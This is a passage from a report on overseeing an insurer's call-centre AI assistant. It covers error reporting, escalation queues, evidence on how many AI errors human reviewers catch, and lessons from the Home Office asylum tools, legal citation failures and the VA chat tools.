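6. By the end of the next working day, the document owner lists everyone who received the wrong answer. The claims team contacts urgent cases the same day and all others within a week.
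7. The helpdesk tells the person who reported the error what it found.

The times are judgements, and the insurer should adjust them once it knows how many reports arrive. The report button should attach the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and the version of each part of the system, since an agent with a customer on the line won't copy these out.

The duty claims manager needs the authority to help the customer as well as to correct the assistant. For example, a customer whose house has flooded may need approval for a hotel that night. If the manager can only confirm that the assistant was wrong, the agent has to start again with another department.

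DSIT considered a different arrangement for Ask Ops. Employees would rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which would feed a dashboard figure called "current user happiness". They could also email urgent problems to the developers through a form. The ratings would reveal answers that annoyed people, but an employee who believes a wrong answer may well give it a thumbs up. The insurer should send reports to people who know the policies, because developers can repair a broken search but can't decide what the leave policy says.

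### Switching off a source

Withdrawing a document is quick, but it can make the answers worse. If the helpdesk withdraws the 2026 wording because of a wrong number in one clause, the search may return the 2024 wording instead. Customers would then hear the wrong limits for everything else in the policy. Switching off the affected topic is safer, so that the software replies "Call the helpdesk about empty homes" to every question about it. Whatever the helpdesk withdraws, somebody should immediately ask the assistant the question that went wrong and two or three related ones.

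Switching off the whole assistant also disrupts work, because agents ask 600 questions an hour, far more than a helpdesk can answer. They need an ordinary document search and the bank of published answers, both of which must work when the assistant is off. The insurer should practise the switch-off on a quiet morning so that the duty manager is less likely to hesitate on a busy day.

### Correcting answers that customers have already heard

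If the assistant gives the 30-day limit to 20 customers a day who have 2026 policies, and an agent reports the mistake on the third day, about 60 customers may have heard that they have no cover. The insurer cannot wait for them to complain.

The assistant's records contain each agent's name and the time of each question, but should not contain the customer's name. The telephone system records which customer each agent was speaking to. The insurer can match the two to list the customers without putting more personal data into the assistant. The list will include some customers whose agent ignored the answer or noticed the mistake, but calling them does no harm. It will miss customers whose agent looked something up before calling them back, so the claims team should also ask the agents on the list about such calls.

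The message should state the old answer, the correct one and what the customer can do now, because an apology alone would not tell them what their policy covers. For example: "On 3 June we told you that your policy did not cover your burst pipe. That was wrong. Your policy does cover it, and we will also consider repairs you have already paid for."

Copies of the wrong answer must also be removed. An agent may have pasted it into a customer's file, a team chat or private notes, where a colleague could find it months later. *Practical briefing* (2026), an AI-assisted guide that reports no testing of its own, suggests a sensible exercise in which a team puts a harmless error into a working copy, traces everywhere the copy ends up and records who can correct it in each place. The insurer could use an invented document title to find out whether it can correct a customer's file as easily as its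 intranet.

### Too many escalations and too few

At a cut-off of 0.6, the helpdesk receives 400 low-confidence questions a day and 270 that the assistant declined, which together make 67 an hour over a ten-hour day. Seven employees who each answer 12 an hour can handle up to 84. By the queueing formula used for the reviewers, an agent waits a little under two minutes on average. If a manager adds a listed topic that brings in another 130 questions a day, the volume rises by 19%, to 80 an hour, but the average wait rises to about 13 minutes. Above 84 an hour, the queue grows for as long as the rush continues.

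Agents will not wait 13 minutes with a customer on the line, and Caddy's advisers complained about waits of around four minutes. Agents also learn that the wait is often pointless, because 260 of the 400 low-confidence drafts were correct. Some will guess, and others will reword the question until the assistant answers it. If the assistant correctly declines an unanswerable question 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, three attempts have a 49% chance of producing an answer (1 − 0.8³). Both workarounds shorten the queue, which a manager could mistake for an improvement.

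The insurer can reduce the queue without giving up the protection. It can show agents the retrieved clauses while they wait, so that they can settle easy questions themselves. Helpdesk staff can mark which questions needed their help, and the insurer can drop any trigger that rarely passes on such questions. Urgent reports should bypass the queue.

Too few escalations are harder to notice because the helpdesk looks calm. If agents recognise one in ten of the 300 daily wrong answers and report half of those, the insurer receives 15 reports a day and misses the other 285 errors. An inbox like the one the Home Office provides for its asylum tools receives only the errors that staff notice and choose to report. If reports fall from 15 a day to five, the assistant may have improved or the agents may have given up reporting. The insurer can find out which by having experts mark a random sample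 of answers. If 5% are still wrong, the agents are reporting fewer of the errors.

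## How many wrong answers human reviewers catch

The earlier estimate of what review costs assumed that reviewers catch half of the wrong answers they see. Researchers have tested how realistic this is by planting errors in AI drafts and asking professionals to approve or use the drafts. In the experiment most like a review gate, doctors caught about a third of the errors.

### Doctors approving replies to patients

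Biro and colleagues published this experiment in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 messages from invented patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
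- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

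Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without changing it. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. The insurer therefore shouldn't treat an edit as proof that the reviewer checked the facts.

The study was small and had no comparison group of doctors who wrote replies without AI. Some doctors might have given outdated vaccination advice even without AI.

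### Results from other kinds of work

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got recommendations with planted errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with correct recommendations scored 85%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

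That figure is an average over all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three faulty cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger for doctors who read the recommendations, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of doctors consulted them.

Doctors did better in a study of an assistant that, like the insurer's, retrieves documents and cites them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and its sources and could change their own. The assistant made enough mistakes that none had to be planted. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). Answering first may have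 helped, but call-centre agents usually ask the assistant because they don't have an answer.

In the most encouraging study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students each checked 12 debt cases against seven legal requirements. The debtors in these cases had not responded to the court. Students who also saw AI recommendations were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the AI's natural mistakes but accepted a few that students without AI had judged correctly. They had far more help than most reviewers get, including 80 minutes of training, a checklist, up to ten minutes per case and quotations from the case files.

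In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals AI analyses of marketing data, with the method explained in ordinary language. The researchers repeatedly told participants that the AI often makes mistakes and asked them to look for some. Participants still frequently missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognise. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested non-profit caseworkers on questions about benefits and found that wrong suggestions misled them too.

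Experienced reviewers catch more wrong AI answers than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 80% when it was right. Very experienced radiologists did so 46% and 82% of the time. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong decision 66% of the time, and members of the public 76%.

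These percentages measure different things, so the insurer can't average them into a catch rate for its own reviewers. A rate of 60% is plausible for trained people with enough time and the right documents, but optimistic for anyone else.

### What makes errors easy to miss

Wrong answers are rarer at the insurer than in the patient-message study, where four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. A reviewer at the insurer who reads 20 answers an hour would see about one wrong answer in that time. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people watching for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals get rarer and the watch gets longer. Long queues are therefore likely to make reviewers miss a larger share of errors, even if nobody hurries.

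Improving the assistant can have the same effect. Suppose the insurer halves its wrong answers from 300 a day to 150, but reviewers become less alert and catch 40% instead of 60%. The number they miss falls by only a quarter, from 120 to 90.

 *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they had stopped checking once it seemed to be doing well.

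**Omissions.** A reviewer can look up a number that seems wrong, but nothing in the answer points her to an exception it leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses legal drafting, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. For example, she has to know or reread the cancellation terms to notice that a refund answer leaves out the home-sale exception.

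Omissions can also be more common than inventions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes that found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. But reviewers can miss visible errors too. The doctors in Biro's study overlooked a wrong medicine name about as often as signs of a blood clot.

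When doctors in the dermatology study saw no support for a wrong answer in its citations, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they kept their correct one in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder, but the result suggests that a link to the 2024 wording could make the wrong burst-pipe answer harder to catch.

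Fluent wording probably has a similar effect, since a confident sentence gives no hint of a mistake, but none of the studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* tested this directly.

**Difficult checks and corrections.** *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. At many review gates, reviewers can approve an answer with one click but must write a new one if they reject it. The insurer could let reviewers reject an answer with one click too and have someone else write the replacement.

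The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Worledge and colleagues studied a Los Angeles court where attorneys spend about four minutes on a case and have to verify over a dozen requirements. They audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% were for too much money, and 32% needed corrections before being granted. In one sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection on the audited requirements, but the court rejected none of the six. Students without AI rejected 8 of 11 such cases, but they had a checklist as well as more time.

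*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in about 7% of all assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate under pressure. *What's the Difference?* (2026) mentions another pathology result, in which time pressure weakened AI advice's tendency to reinforce an expert's own mistake. A rushed reviewer may trust the AI no more than a relaxed one does, but still has less time to open the policy.

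### Which remedies have measured effects

Showing the source text helps in some experiments. The law students' assistant quoted passages and highlighted them in the original files, but the comparison group had no AI, so the study does not isolate the effect of the quotations. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested the effect of evidence alone on a fact-checking task. Showing people only the evidence that an AI had found improved their accuracy when the AI's own verdict was right and did not measurably reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Some fuller forms of help improved accuracy the most when the AI was right and reduced it the most when the AI was wrong.

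Highlighting made no notable difference in *AI Knows Best?*, and the dermatology study shows how a relevant-looking source can mislead. The insurer's reviewers should probably see the policy clause and the customer's policy year before the drafted answer, so that they can form their own view first, as the dermatologists did. This may take longer than the three minutes allowed for each review, so it suits high-risk questions best.

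Hiding the AI's answer could have a similar benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5 points, which could be chance, on questions it had got wrong. People who worked through smaller subtasks without seeing the model's answers did not show this difference, but they did much worse on the questions the model had got right.

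The best-measured remedy is a warning about the particular answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors were given six cases, three with planted errors, as in the Pakistani trial. In addition to the recommendations, half of the doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, saw a score and a red, amber or green light based on ratings from three different models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

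The trial doesn't show which part of the warning worked. The insurer could try a similar warning using its model judges, but they would have to detect the errors that its reviewers miss. A green light on a wrong answer could make reviewers more likely to approve it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", had the weakest and most mixed effects. Explanations from the AI could increase reliance on wrong answers. Describing where a system tends to fail was more promising, and in one study it helped people find errors on three kinds of task.

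The doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In training, the insurer should tell its reviewers that the assistant confuses policy years and drops exceptions, and show them real examples from its own records.

Forced checks, which make people answer a question before they can continue, may not help reviewers catch more errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested them on AI-assisted writing. People asked about the assumptions behind the AI's plan overlooked fewer faulty outputs than people asked "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people with no check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin,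 Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a review screen to list the task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. That could make the redesign a poor choice for a gate, since confident reviewers may look less closely.

An organisation can also plant test errors in the review queue to keep reviewers alert, but there is little evidence that this works. The closest evidence comes from a study in which Dissanayake and colleagues observed 36 programmers working with a coding agent. The programmers readily identified faulty code when a visible failure drew attention to it, but often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. One of the people interviewed earlier said that discovering an invented article had prompted more careful checking. The interviews did not establish how long such an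 effect lasts.

Wrong answers planted as tests are useful for measuring the catch rate. If one reviewer catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to judge her by. If the whole team catches 60 of 100, the interval is about 50% to 69%. The software has to remove every planted answer before it can reach an agent, whatever the reviewer decides.

A second reader is the most expensive remedy, and its value depends on whether the two readers notice different things. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews by human experts identified a planted flaw. Another similar reviewer would have made little difference.

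### Why a second check catches less than its own rate suggests

Suppose the insurer reviews every answer. Its reviewers catch 60% of the 300 wrong ones, which leaves 120. If the agents then catch 30% of those, 84 remain, so the two checks together catch 72% of the errors.

This calculation assumes that the errors the reviewers missed are no harder to spot than the rest, but the reviewers will have removed most of the easy ones. In the table below, half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle. Agents checking all 300 alone would catch half of the obvious errors and a tenth of the subtle ones, so they would still catch 30% overall.

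| Kind of error | Wrong answers | Reviewers catch | Left for agents | Agents catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 150 | 96% | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Subtle | 150 | 24% | 114 | 10% | 103 |
| All | 300 | 60% | 120 | 12% | 106 |

The agents are as good as before, but they catch only 12% of the errors that reach them. In the worst case, they can spot only errors that the reviewers also spot, so the second check catches none of the 120 that remain. Agents may also read an answer less carefully if they know somebody has approved it.

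The cheaper plan, in which people review only the riskiest 5% of answers, relies even more on the agents. Only 15 wrong answers reach a reviewer, who catches nine. Agents receive the other 291, including the six the reviewer missed, which could be the most expensive. If the agents catch 30%, about 204 remain.

The insurer can measure the overlap by giving the same 100 test errors to reviewers and agents separately. If reviewers catch 60, agents catch 30 and the two checks are independent, both groups should catch about 18 of the same errors. If they share 28, the agents have found only two that the reviewers missed.

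Checks that work in different ways should overlap less in the errors they catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could also add up when several systems check the same text. For the insurer, software that compares the policy year in the answer with the customer's record would probably add more than a second person reading the same draft.

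### Two formal reviews that missed invented sources

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte completed a report for the Australian government on the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. The report cited academic works that did not exist. According to a letter from Deloitte that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released, staff had used AI shortly before delivering the report to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking AI output against the sources. The letter says that a review of the output "corrected some errors" but did not identify them all.

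After a newspaper asked about four of the sources in a Deloitte report, Deloitte investigated and found more mistakes. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Newsday (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars.

A reviewer might expect formatting to change the punctuation in citations but not the facts. Comparing the citations before and after formatting would have shown every altered title, much as a side-by-side comparison shows the changes to a prompt.

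The American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had a similar failure in April 2026. An emergency motion it filed on 9 April contained invented case citations and misquoted authorities, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. Lawyers for the other side found the errors. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and that the training repeatedly warns about invented cases. The firm told the court that its staff had not followed its AI policies and that a second internal review had also missed the errors, according to PYMNTS.

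In both cases, outsiders exposed the errors in a document they could read and check, which a customer on the phone usually can't do.

The two cases can't show how often formal review fails, because a review that catches an invented source rarely makes the news. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, notes that a database of similar court incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many involved small firms or people without a lawyer, who may have had nobody to review their work.

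Software could catch many invented citations before filing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84% of the errors. Its F1 score of 55% implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A firm with one motion to file can check every warning, but at the same rates the insurer would have to investigate about 620 answers a day to find 250 of the 300 wrong ones.

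## What happens when frontline staff use an approved assistant

After an organisation approves an assistant, frontline staff still have to ask it a good question, apply the answer to the right person and explain it correctly. The Home Office's Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises official notes about applicants' home countries, has been through a trial and a full rollout.

### The asylum policy search trial

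The Home Office tested the tool between October and December 2024 in two of its decision-making units. Fifty caseworkers used it and logged 270 cases, while 30 worked without it and logged 214.

Caseworkers with the tool spent an average of 37 minutes less per case researching country policy than those without it. They saved about 12 minutes before the applicant's interview and 25 while writing the decision. Both groups handled cases with a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases probably don't explain the difference.

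Users said the tool gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Of the 39 who answered a survey, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and 5% were not. Only 54% said they would keep using it, which is surprisingly low for a tool that supposedly saves more than half an hour per case. Some saw no benefit over searching the notes directly.

Assessors also checked a sample of decisions for quality. A similar proportion passed in both groups, so the Home Office concluded that the tool did not appear to affect decision quality.

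### Why the results are uncertain

The caseworkers reported their own times and knew whether they had the tool, so those who liked it may have underestimated how long they spent on research. The Home Office also didn't publish the total research time, so 37 minutes could be a quarter of it or nearly all of it.

The number of logged cases also casts doubt on the time savings. Caseworkers with the tool logged an average of 5.4 cases each, compared with 7.1 for those without it. If the tool saved so much time, one would expect the caseworkers who had it to log more. Some people may have failed to log every case or worked fewer days, but then the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

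The Home Office chose the units because they were available, so they may have been less busy than other units. Caseworkers were required to open the full country note instead of relying on the tool's summary. The evaluation doesn't report how often they opened it, so part of the saving may have come from skipping this check.

The 82% reflects caseworkers' judgments of whether answers were sufficient, so it is not an accuracy rate. A caseworker who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, so she could easily rate a wrong answer as sufficient if it came with a convincing reference.

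The quality check would have missed all but a large effect. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by Britain's chief inspector of borders and immigration, says the Home Office's routine checks put 7% of decisions in the lowest quality band in the year to March 2025. This band is for decisions that are probably wrong or contain a serious error on a matter such as safeguarding. If the tool raised that share to 10%, the Home Office would need to check about 1,350 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, by the method used earlier for release tests. It had 270 and 214 cases in the two groups and checked only a sample of them.

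Rare harm is even harder to rule out. If assessors had checked all 270 cases and found no harm from the tool, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1%, or 110 people in every 10,000.

The quality scores are also unreliable. For the 12 months to October 2025, Tuckett calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62%. The inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

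### What changed after the rollout

The Home Office recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and evaluating it again afterwards. By July 2025, every decision-making unit had the tool.

The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers had training on the tool and an inbox for reporting errors, but no standard operating procedure. So they may have no written instructions on what to do, for example, when the tool's summary seems to disagree with the full note.

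When an MP also asked about error rates, Norris gave the 9% figure from the pilot of the interview summary tool but none for the policy search. On 28 April, Norris said expert testing of the policy search was continuing. But in August another minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that it had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

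The department could still measure the tool's accuracy with fairly little work, because it logs every question, as Norris told MPs. If experts spent 20 minutes on each of 400 randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs, the review would take 133 hours, or about four weeks for one person.

Caseworkers were less enthusiastic in the inspector's survey than in the trial. Of the 252 who answered in the summer of 2025, 38% had used the policy search and 56% had used no AI tool. Among those who rated the AI tools they had used, 52% agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. Only 40% agreed that the tools had made them more productive, and 28% disagreed. These questions covered all AI tools, and some caseworkers had only just received the policy search, so the answers may not reflect its later performance. The inspectors described the search's effectiveness and reliability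 as varied.

### The critics' case

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools and commission an independent evaluation. Its main complaint about the policy search is that nobody checks the text it generates. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* adds that the official country notes are already summaries, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries". It also says the notes are slow to update, and that caseworkers under pressure may rely on the tool too much.

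The assistant's summary of a case note is a risk because it can leave out a qualification that was in the note. A caseworker can avoid this by opening the note, but the note is itself only a summary, as it was before the department introduced AI. The objection to outdated notes is therefore partly about the notes themselves rather than the assistant.

The campaigners also write that a caseworker in the policy search pilot complained about missing references, but in the Home Office evaluation this complaint is about the interview summaries.

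Open Rights Group doubts that the tools have made the system faster. Its analysis, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, found that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures don't show that the tools slowed anyone down, because the backlog had shrunk and caseworkers had been leaving at 42% a year. But any time the tools save hasn't led to more decisions.

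Bot Mutiny reports that the Home Office replied that staff cannot use the tools in isolation and that it regularly monitors the tools' performance. If expert testing of the policy search has stopped, this monitoring may consist mainly of the inbox and general quality checks, which cover about 2% of decisions. Those checks can find a bad decision without revealing that a wrong summary caused it.

Little more information is public. The Home Office refused a request for further information about its evaluation of the pilots, and the information regulator, the ICO, upheld the refusal in June in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). It accepted that the material concerned the development of government policy and information that others had provided in confidence.

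### Customer support and benefits advice

The evidence on speed is better for call centres. *Redefining CX with Agentic AI* (2025) cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on more than 5,000 support agents, in which those given an AI assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour. The same paper reports a 38% fall in call times for a client of Minerva CQ, a call-centre assistant, but this is much weaker evidence because it comes from a vendor's case study of an unnamed client.

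Neither figure measures how many customers received wrong information. At the insurer, a customer who is wrongly told she has no cover may thank the agent and hang up. Her call is short, and the agent may record the issue as resolved.

The insurer may learn more from repeat calls. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, used records of 2.56 million customer service chats over eight weeks. The records included follow-up contacts, as well as customer ratings for only about 15% of chats. The insurer could similarly count how many customers ring again about the same problem within two weeks, though it would miss those who believed the wrong answer.

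The Alibaba records also show that agents were handling an average of 2.7 chats at once when a new one began, so they could give little attention to each answer. An agent with two other customers waiting would find it hard to follow an instruction to read the source document carefully.

In benefits work, an assistant's value depends heavily on its accuracy. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to American food aid, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped caseworkers answer factual questions. Gosciak and colleagues found that wrong suggestions mislead caseworkers.

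### Chat tools for clinicians at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) let clinical staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department had no way to measure how much clinicians used the tools for patient care.

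Clinicians pasted notes or a transcript into these tools and added an instruction, often to draft a record of the visit. Unlike the insurer's assistant, the tools did not search a collection of approved documents. Two employees had built an app for sharing prompts, and 79 of the 135 prompts in it were clinical. The department did not evaluate the prompts or their output centrally.

The department classed Ambient AI Scribe, a separate tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact. This meant testing before release, continuing monitoring and additional human oversight. The chat tools had none of these safeguards, although most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job.

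VA leaders stressed the responsibility of individual users, and one said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Federal policy directed agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and a long approval process could have encouraged staff to use tools outside the department's control. The leaders also compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine links to existing pages, while these tools write new text that can go into a patient's record.

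The inspectors searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. But the search could have missed harm involving AI, because the system had no category for AI and the department could not tell which records staff had written with its help. A safety manager could report harm to a patient without knowing that a chat tool had contributed to it.

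The review identified a risk but documented no injured patients. The department's health service accepted two of the review's three recommendations in full and the third in principle. It plans to have rules for clinical use, testing and monitoring by April 2027.

The insurer can avoid the same blind spot by labelling AI-written text in customer files. If it later discovers that the assistant has been leaving out an exception, it can use the labels to find the affected letters and notes.

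### Errors that begin after approval

An assistant can pass every test and still contribute to mistakes that depend on what the agent asks, hears, says or copies. The table shows six such mistakes at the insurer.

| Error | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague question | The agent types "Pipe burst, covered?" The assistant says yes, but the home had been empty for 70 days | A release test with questions this short, or a reviewer who asks for the missing details before approving the answer |
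| Missing fact about the customer | The customer doesn't mention that she has let the house to a tenant, which her policy excludes | No gate, unless a reviewer has the customer's record and it mentions the tenant. Software could ask who lives there before answering |
| Correct rule, wrong case | The agent counts six weeks from the customer's flight. Before that, she had spent three weeks at her daughter's, so the home had been empty for 63 days | A check after use, such as a claims handler asking for the dates |
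| Caveat lost in speech | "We pay up to £10,000 for a hotel if we approve the booking first" becomes "You can claim up to £10,000 for a hotel" | A check after use, by comparing the call recording with the answer |
| Old answer copied again | The agent reads the £5,000 hotel limit from notes she saved in 2024 | No gate before use, because she never asks the assistant. A review of calls or emails could find it later |
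| Unapproved tool | The agent pastes a complaint into a public chatbot and sends its reply, which promises a payment the policy excludes | No gate before use. Security software may block the website, and a review of sent emails may find the promise |

Approving every answer in advance would help mainly with vague questions. In most other cases, the reviewer would see a reasonable question and a correct answer, or would have nothing to review.

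These errors can greatly reduce the benefit of review. Suppose that 4% of the assistant's 5,700 correct daily answers go wrong in use. Customers then hear 228 wrong answers as well as the assistant's own 300, or 528 in total. If reviewers catch 60% of the 300 but can't see the other 228, about 348 remain, and review has prevented only about a third of all errors. The 4% is a guess, but the insurer could estimate the real rate by comparing a random sample of call recordings with the answers on the agents' screens.

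The wording of an answer can make it less likely that the customer misses a condition. An agent with an anxious customer on the line may read out the amount and stop before the condition, so the document owner could put the condition first: "Once we have approved the booking, we will pay up to £10,000 for a hotel." An agent who stops halfway through this sentence has said something incomplete but not false. The insurer could also text the full sentence to the customer during the call, so she doesn't have to remember it.

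To address the wrong-case error, the assistant should ask for facts in the form the rule uses. "When did someone last sleep in the home?" is a better question than "How long was she away?", which may lead the agent to count from the flight.

Private notes are harder to control because they are often quicker to use than the official system. Tuckett found evidence of unapproved local guidance in the asylum units, although managers said it should not exist. The department had begun looking for it. The insurer could also look for private notes, then publish the most useful ones as approved answers with expiry dates. If the software also adds a date and a link whenever an agent copies an answer, a colleague who finds the text later will at least know how old it is.

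### Why staff use unapproved tools

In the inspector's survey, 38 of the 252 caseworkers, or 15%, said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones in interviews or decisions. The inspectors also found evidence of inappropriate use of Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and asylum decision letters. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these cases.

The true share could be higher, because staff may not want to admit breaking a rule. It could also be lower among caseworkers generally, if people interested in AI were more likely to answer.

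Confusion may have been part of the problem. The Home Office introduced Copilot at about the same time as the policy search, but did not let caseworkers use it for interviews or decisions. Managers blamed the overlap for low awareness of the policy search. Caseworkers could easily assume that a program their employer had installed was suitable for all their work.

The approved tool also did less than many caseworkers wanted. In the trial survey, 75% said the Home Office could improve it, for example by adding more sources. The department had limited the tool's functions to prevent over-reliance and protect caseworkers' independence. This is a sensible aim, but a caseworker who wants help with a letter may turn to a tool without those limits.

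The insurer should therefore base its rule on tasks instead of product names. For example, agents may use Copilot to tidy up meeting notes but not to tell a customer what a policy covers. If many agents are using public chatbots to write emails, the insurer needs to either approve a tool for that task or give them more time to write. Blocking the chatbot websites would prevent some misuse, but agents could still reach them on their own phones.

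The insurer would probably learn more from an anonymous survey than from a disciplinary investigation, at least at first. The questions should cover which task the agent was trying to complete and what the approved assistant could not do.

### When "the user must check" is a real safeguard

Many organisations rely on a rule that employees check every AI answer before using it. This can work well for refunds. The agent opens the linked clause, compares it with the answer and confirms the customer's policy year. If each check takes 20 seconds, an agent who uses six answers a day spends two minutes checking them. Across the call centre, the checks take 33 hours a day, compared with 300 hours if a separate reviewer spent three minutes on each answer.

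Unlike that reviewer, the agent can ask the customer for a missing fact. But she needs to check the answer against both its source and the customer's circumstances, because a link to the wrong year's policy will seem to confirm a wrong answer.

Agents can't realistically follow the rule when checking an answer means reading several documents. At three minutes per answer, each agent would spend 18 minutes a day checking, usually with a customer waiting. On a complicated question about cover, an agent may also not know enough to notice what is missing, however long she reads, so these questions should go to a specialist.

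Agents' call-time targets also have to include time for checking. If the assistant shortens an average call by one minute and the insurer lowers its target by the same amount, agents who check an answer will miss the target. It would be better to lower the target by 40 seconds and leave 20 for the check.

The asylum service shows how targets can work against a checking rule. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full country note and read all the evidence, but 84% of those in the inspector's survey said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, the same month the policy search reached the last units. The inspectors did not link the two events, but a caseworker who is behind on her targets has a reason to rely on the summary instead of reading the full note.

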